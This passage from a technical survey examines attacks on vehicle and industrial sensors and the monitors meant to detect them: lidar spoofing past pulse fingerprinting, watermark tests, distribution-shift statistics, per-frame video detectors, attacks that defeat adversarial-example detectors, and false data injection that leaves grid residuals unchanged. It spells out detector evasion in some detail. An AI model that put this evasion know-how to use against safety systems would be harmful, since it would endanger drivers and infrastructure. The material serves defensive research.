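Hiding a real object requires less precision. An attacker can flood the lidar with so many pulses that it loses the genuine reflections. To resist this, some lidars send two pulses per measurement with a random gap between them, and reject returning pairs with a different gap. Hayakawa, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive High Frequency Removal Attack to Bypass Pulse Fingerprinting*, found that the tolerance for timing errors undermines this check. If the lidar accepts gaps within a window of length T_tol, and false pulses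 arrive every T_att, the probability that some pair passes is ideally

min(1, T_tol / T_att).

The attacker does not have to guess the random gap, because a dense enough stream of pulses contains a pair that fits any gap. If the window is 40 nanoseconds, for example, a stream with pulses 100 nanoseconds apart passes 40% of the time, and one with pulses 40 nanoseconds apart always passes.

The false pulses also have to be stronger than the real reflections, and firing continuously at this rate overheats the laser. Hayakawa and colleagues avoided the overheating by firing only while the lidar was scanning the target area. On two commercial lidars, they removed 96% and 99% of the points in that area, compared with 20% and 3% for the older method. In one test, a person standing 3 metres away almost vanished from the data. The spoofing laser was only 2 metres from the lidar, so the test provides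 little evidence about attacks from a distance.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a chip that sets new random parameters for every shot. The paper assumes that an attacker may know the chip's design but cannot predict the parameters.

### Hiding a signal in control commands

In dynamic watermarking, a controller tests a sensor by adding small random changes to the commands it sends to the machine being measured, such as giving a motor slightly more or less power. The machine responds to these changes, so genuine sensor readings contain traces of them.

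Earlier researchers proposed this against replay attacks like the one by Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them in a loop during each attack. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, extended the idea to arbitrary false readings. For a machine described by a single number, genuine readings z follow

z[t+1] = a · z[t] + b · (g[t] + e[t]) + w[t+1],

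where g is the normal command, e is the secret random change (the watermark) and w is natural disturbance. The constants a and b describe how the machine responds. The controller knows everything except w, so it can subtract the other terms from each reading and check whether the remainder looks like normal disturbance.

Suppose that b = 1, the disturbance has a variance of 1 and the watermark has a variance of 0.5. With genuine readings, the remainder has a variance of 1. A replayed recording contains an old watermark instead of the current one, so the variance rises to 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. About 50 readings are enough to tell the two cases apart with a 5% chance of error either way. Reducing the watermark's variance to 0.05 would disturb the machine less, but the test would need about 2,400 readings.

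Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that, under suitable conditions, malicious sensors can avoid detection only if the distortion they add has an average power of zero over time. This holds even if every sensor is malicious and they all cooperate. The result doesn't rule out a brief false reading, which adds nothing to the long-run average but can still be dangerous in a moving car.

The proof also assumes that the controller has an accurate linear model of the machine and that the communication network is secure. An intermediary who changes readings looks much like a malicious sensor to the controller, so the method should still work if the intermediary cannot see the watermark. An intermediary who can read the commands could use the same equation to calculate convincing false readings.

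According to *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020), researchers have tried dynamic watermarking on a laboratory process-control system, a transport testbed and a real autonomous vehicle. The method only detects attacks, but *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) combines detection with switching between sensors.

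The controller could test a camera this way by making tiny random steering movements and checking that the view shifts accordingly. A replayed video would fail this check. Live video with a false stop sign pasted in would probably pass, because the rest of the picture would still move correctly. Live video with a small perturbation added to every frame would probably pass too.

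## Monitoring inputs for distribution shift and tampering

A receiver can also look for tampering by examining the data, which requires neither a key in the sensor nor requests to it. Monitoring software can check whether the stream as a whole has changed, whether a single input looks abnormal, and whether an input is consistent with other sensors' readings and the laws of physics. Each check suits different kinds of tampering. Each also sometimes flags genuine data, which is a serious problem when a camera delivers 20 or 30 frames a second.

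### Comparing recent inputs with a reference set

A two-sample test compares a reference set of trusted inputs with a window of recent ones. It calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. The test raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 0.05.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on one number per input, such as a frame's average brightness. Let F_ref(v) be the share of reference inputs with a value of at most v, and F_new(v) the same share for the recent window. The test statistic is

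D = max over v of |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|.

If 30% of the reference frames have a brightness of 80 or less, but 55% of recent frames do, then D is at least 0.25.

An image contains thousands of values, so monitoring software usually runs the test on a few features that a neural network computes from it. Testing K features separately raises the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by requiring a p-value below 0.05/K.

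Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It uses a kernel, a function that is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set and also between the two sets, the result is 0. If the average between the sets is only 0.4, the result rises to 0.4. The software repeatedly shuffles inputs between the two sets and recalculates the result to find out how large a value chance alone could produce.

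*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many such tests on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The best method ran a KS test on each of the classifier's output probabilities, which the system computes anyway. Its detection rate depended on the window size and on how many of the images had changed.

| Share of images altered | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
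|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

These rates are averages over several kinds of change, including noise, rotation and missing classes. For adversarial examples made with FGSM, the single-step method, the rate was 43% with 100 images and 83% with 1,000. But Rabanser and colleagues do not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks. Many different images produce the same features, so an attacker could alter images without changing the features.

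An alarm also doesn't reveal the cause. The tests detected a shift between the official training and test images of the MNIST digits, which researchers generally treat as random samples from one source. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, but this didn't affect the classifier. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to pick out the images most typical of the new data, then having people label them to check whether the original model still classifies them correctly.

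### Results from 2026

The choice of features can determine whether a test works. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of the earlier study using raw pixels instead of the classifier's outputs. With 1,000 colour photographs, their two KS methods detected none of the adversarial shifts and MMD detected 7%. FGSM is designed to change the classifier's outputs and barely changes the overall statistics of the pixels, so testing the outputs is a better way to detect it.

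Pullu and colleagues also tested much larger windows, using 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They added an artificial label to each row, altered some of the labels, and examined the data in windows of about 2.75 million rows. When the alterations affected 5.2% to 10.3% of the whole stream, a fast version of MMD detected 80.4% of the altered windows and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others. When the alterations affected 0.29% to 0.57%, it could not reliably tell altered windows from unaltered ones. The researchers set the alarm threshold from natural variation between windows, and caution that better calibration might reveal smaller changes.

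The KS test flagged every window in this experiment, altered or not, because some columns contained identification numbers and the reference set covered a different range of them. A camera monitor that included frame numbers or clock times among its features would probably fail the same way.

Small windows can be enough to detect a shift when every input has changed. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of KS, detected the change consistently with 16 images, while other tests needed 32 or 64. A drone camera at 30 frames a second would supply 64 frames in about two seconds.

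Almansour and Tonguz also tried six methods that judge each image separately. These responded within 4 milliseconds but were much less accurate. At a threshold that caught 95% of the images from the new collection, they also flagged 83% to 88% of ordinary images.

The results for small windows may not carry over to live video. Sixteen consecutive frames of the same street are nearly identical, so they contain far less information than sixteen separate photographs. A standard test treats the frames as independent and may raise an alarm just because the car has turned onto a different street.

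### Why a rare change hardly moves the statistic

Suppose that an intermediary alters a share s of the inputs and leaves the rest alone. If F_alt describes the altered inputs, the window follows

F_new = (1 − s)F_ref + sF_alt,

so F_new − F_ref = s(F_alt − F_ref). The expression in brackets can never exceed 1, so the tampering can raise the KS statistic to at most about s. For two sets of n independent inputs, chance alone produces a statistic of up to about 1.36√(2/n) in 95% of cases. The tampering therefore stands out only when n is greater than roughly 3.7/s².

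| Share of inputs altered | Inputs needed, at least | Time at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 370 | 12 seconds |
| 1% | 37,000 | 21 minutes |
| 0.1% | 3.7 million | 34 hours |
| 0.01% | 370 million | About 140 days |

These sizes assume the most conspicuous tampering possible. If the altered inputs differed from the others only half as much, the test would need four times as many inputs. MMD follows the same pattern, because its squared statistic shrinks with s² while chance variation shrinks with 1/n.

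Window length matters when the altered inputs arrive together. A false stop sign that lasts for 52 frames fills 81% of a 64-frame window but only 0.07% of an hour of video at 20 frames a second. An operator could run tests on both short and long windows, although this would cause more false alarms. No window length helps much against an intermediary who hides one cracked part in every 10,000.

### Checking each frame against the one before

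Monitors that check inputs one at a time do not have this problem with rare changes. Earlier examples include the detector for altered features in split models and the bus monitor for pulse and motion sensors. Peri and Wool built seven such detectors for their test car, four that examine the information sent with each frame and three that examine the picture.

| Detector | What triggers an alarm | How an attacker could avoid it |
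|---|---|---|
| Constant metadata | Unexpected frame size or colour format | Copy the camera's settings |
| Frame number | A number outside the expected range | Continue from the camera's current number |
| Timestamp | A gap that does not match the frame rate | Continue the camera's timestamps |
| Timestamp rate | Timestamps that run faster or slower than a separate clock | Send frames at the normal rate |
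| Frame difference | Two nearly identical frames | Use a moving picture |
| Colour histogram | A sudden change in the mix of colours | Change only a small part of the frame |
| Optical flow | Distinctive points that do not match the previous frame | Change only a small part of the frame |

The first attack tested was fairly basic and repeated one picture of a stop sign. It used the right frame size and continued the camera's frame numbers, but its timestamps started from zero. The frame-difference detector raised an alarm throughout the attack. The timestamp, colour and optical-flow detectors raised alarms at the start and end, when the picture switched. The frame-number detector missed the start and raised a false alarm when the network lost a packet.

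A stripe or patch keeps the genuine frame's number, timestamp and dimensions, so the metadata detectors have nothing to find. That leaves the picture. The colour detector sorts pixels into 3,000 combinations of hue and saturation and ignores brightness, which makes it less sensitive to changes in lighting. If p_k and q_k are the shares of pixels with colour k in the previous and current frames, the distance between the frames is

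d = √(1 − Σₖ √(p_k q_k)).

The distance d is 0 for identical mixes of colours and 1 for frames with no colours in common. If an attacker replaces a share s of the pixels and the others stay the same, the sum cannot fall below 1 − s, so d can be at most √s. This limit is 0.33 for a stripe that covers 11% of the frame and 0.09 for a patch of 135 by 135 pixels, which covers less than 0.8%. Peri and Wool found that thresholds between 0.35 and 0.45 perfectly separated full frames with a stop sign from genuine ones in their own recordings. At those thresholds, neither the stripe nor the patch could trigger an alarm unless ordinary movement in the scene also increased d.

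Peri and Wool tested the colour and optical-flow detectors on 10,000 pairs of consecutive frames from their car and 100,000 pairs from BDD, a public collection of driving videos. Both detectors worked well on full frames. The colour detector still gave acceptable results on stripes, but optical flow did very badly because few of the points it tracks were in the top tenth of the picture.

Neither detector did better than guessing on patches in the BDD videos. In the researchers' own recordings, the colour detector could pick out patches with a stop sign, though less accurately than it picked out stripes. Those recordings came from one urban area in spring daylight. BDD includes night driving and many kinds of weather, so it is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

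### The cost of false alarms

Full-frame injection of a red light was harder to detect than a stop sign. The share of missed attacks fell below 1% only when the detectors wrongly flagged more than 5% of genuine frames. At 20 frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means

0.05 × 20 × 60 = 60 false alarms a minute.

A car that braked at every alarm would be undriveable. Limiting false alarms to one per day of continuous video would require a detector that wrongly flags no more than one frame in 1.7 million.

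Waiting for five alarms in a row is an unreliable way to reduce false alarms, because a tunnel exit or a burst of glare can affect many frames together. If false alarms were independent, five in a row at a 5% rate would occur only about once every two days. The rule would also miss the attack, because the colour and optical-flow detectors respond mainly when a false picture first appears and when it disappears.

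Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. Peri and Wool's combined detector raises an alarm whenever any of its seven detectors does. If each wrongly flagged 1% of frames, independently of the others, the combination would wrongly flag 6.8%. A detector with many false alarms could still help an investigator choose which recordings to watch, or trigger a slower and more reliable check.

### Detectors of adversarial examples

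Small perturbations are hard to find by comparing colours or movement, so researchers have built detectors that look for signs of adversarial examples in the pixels or inside the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and defeated them all. They considered three kinds of attacker: one who does not know about the detector, one who knows how the developer trained it but does not have its parameters, and one who knows everything about it.

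One detection method adds a class for adversarial examples to the classifier. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the extended classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image, measured as straight-line distance, grew by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

Another detector was a separate network, so they combined it with the classifier to make a single target. Let Z_i be the classifier's score for class i and Z_D the detector's score, which is positive when the detector considers an image adversarial. They added an "adversarial" class with the score

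(Z_D + 1) × max over i of Z_i.

Suppose the classifier's highest score is 5. If the detector's score, Z_D, is 0.4, the extra class scores 7 and wins, so the system rejects the image. If Z_D is −0.4, the extra class scores 3, and the image passes with the classifier's label. An ordinary attack that aims for the chosen label therefore also has to push Z_D below zero. This attack also succeeded 100% of the time.

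The two detectors were weaker still on small colour photographs, even when the attacker was unaware of them. To catch 70% of attacks, they had to flag 40% of genuine images. Carlini and Wagner could also attack without the detector's parameters, by training a substitute on different data and relying on the attack to transfer. An intermediary could use the same approach when preparing a universal perturbation or a malicious decoder. Adding the detector's score to the training objective takes more work beforehand but doesn't slow the attack itself.

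Developers now often test their detectors against attackers who know about them. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) includes a test against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, and counts an attack as successful only if the image both misleads the classifier and escapes detection. *USAD* (2026) presents a detector based on a statistical comparison of images, and tests it against an attacker who tries to increase the classifier's error while keeping the test statistic low. This shows that an attacker can also target a batch statistic.

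Attacks can also transfer between detectors. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a detector of adversarial patches, which are small patterns that mislead object detectors. An attack designed to evade it also evaded several other patch detectors, and two of them performed much worse against it than in their published tests against informed attackers.

Detection has made limited progress since 2017. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) added a second network, a verifier, trained on images designed to fool both it and the classifier. If the classifier labels an image "truck" and the verifier gives that label a low probability, the system rejects the image. They set the threshold to reject about 5% of genuine images, then attacked each detector directly.

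| Detector and attack | Share of successful adversarial examples that escaped detection |
|---|---|
| Four standard detectors, change per value limited to 8 of 255 levels | 97–100% |
| Verifier, same limit | 51–57% |
| Verifier, straight-line distance limited to 3.0: CIFAR-10 | 96% |
| Same attack: SVHN (house numbers) | 95% |
| Same attack: STL-10 (larger photographs) | 38% |

The verifier had not encountered the distance-limited attack during training, but the size of the allowed changes may also have contributed to its poor results. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives a distance of about 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 allows a larger overall change than this. STL-10 images are normally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size the same 8-level change would give a distance of about 5.2. A limit of 3.0 would then be stricter, which could explain why the verifier did much better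 on STL-10.

Training against attacks on the verifier provided nearly all the benefit. Without it, the share of attacks that escaped detection on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.8% to 99.8% in one comparison. Even with this training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector caught fewer than half of the attacks in most tests, and it would raise about 90 false alarms a minute on video from a camera running at 30 frames a second. Such a detector is also unlikely to flag an inserted stop sign, because both networks would correctly recognise it.

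### Agreement with motion, lidar and the road

A false picture may look normal but conflict with other measurements. Many cars contain a gyroscope, which measures how fast they turn. If a car turns at ω radians a second and its camera has a focal length of f pixels, distant scenery should move sideways at about fω pixels a second. For a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a turn of 10 degrees a second and video at 20 frames a second, that is about 13 pixels per frame. Video replayed from a straight road would not show this movement.

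A pasted patch would pass that check, so the software also has to examine individual objects. A sign of width W at distance L appears about fW/L pixels wide. A stop sign 0.75 metres across would be 25 pixels wide at 45 metres. If the car is moving towards the sign at 15 metres a second, a second later the sign should be 30 metres away and about 38 pixels wide. If it is still 25 pixels wide, its size is inconsistent with the speed measured at the wheels.

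Lidar offers another check. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart, about seven of them should hit a stop sign 30 metres away. If none reflects back from that distance and direction, the sign is suspicious. At 100 metres, only two beams would hit the sign, so missing reflections would be weaker evidence.

These checks can raise an alarm without changing how the car brakes. The car could still stop at the first stop sign it detects, as the "safety first" principle requires, but warn the driver that the camera and lidar readings don't match. Dirt, rain and poor alignment between the sensors can also cause mismatches, so the alarm threshold has to allow for them.

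A well-prepared attacker could satisfy both checks. If they knew the car's speed, they could make the false sign grow at the right rate. They could also place it over a real speed-limit sign, so that the lidar detects a flat panel where the camera shows one. Needing to know the speed and have a real sign in view limits where and when the attack can happen.

Software can also monitor how the vehicle behaves. Nguyen and colleagues propose identifying attacks on their small robot cars from a combination of steering, processing time and frame rate. The multi-step PGD attack often made the steering swing rapidly back and forth. Replacing a camera frame barely affects the timing, so steering would be the main clue to that kind of attack. But a real bend also changes the steering, and a gyroscope could not distinguish the two because the car turns in both cases. A map could show that the road at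 that point is straight.

### When false data fit the equations

Operators of power grids have long checked their meters against one another. A control centre estimates the state of the grid, x, from its meter readings, z, using

z = Hx + e,

where the matrix H describes how the grid's state determines each reading, and e is measurement error. The software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is what the estimate fails to explain. A large residual suggests a faulty or falsified meter.

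Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) that an attacker who knows H can get past this test. The attacker picks any false change to the state, c, and adds Hc to the readings. The best-fitting estimate then moves by exactly c, and the residual stays the same:

x̂_false = x̂ + c

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

Suppose meter A measures the power flowing into a junction, and meters B and C measure the power flowing out on two lines. Genuine readings of 10, 6 and 4 are consistent because 10 = 6 + 4. If an attacker changes only A to 12, the readings no longer balance and the test can detect the change. If the attacker also changes B to 8, the readings balance again, and the control centre overestimates the power on line B by a third.

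The attacker needs to know the equations and control the right meters. The algebra also assumes linear equations, which only approximate a real grid, so a large false change may leave some residual. Defenders can use the same equations to choose which meters to protect. If B and C send authenticated readings, an attacker who controls only A cannot make a false change that balances. In general, the protected meters must be enough to determine the whole state by themselves.

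The same reasoning applies to a car. If an intermediary controls only the camera data, authenticated lidar and wheel-speed data restrict where a false sign can appear in the image and how it must grow as the car approaches. But the intermediary could still turn a real green light red in the image without contradicting either sensor.
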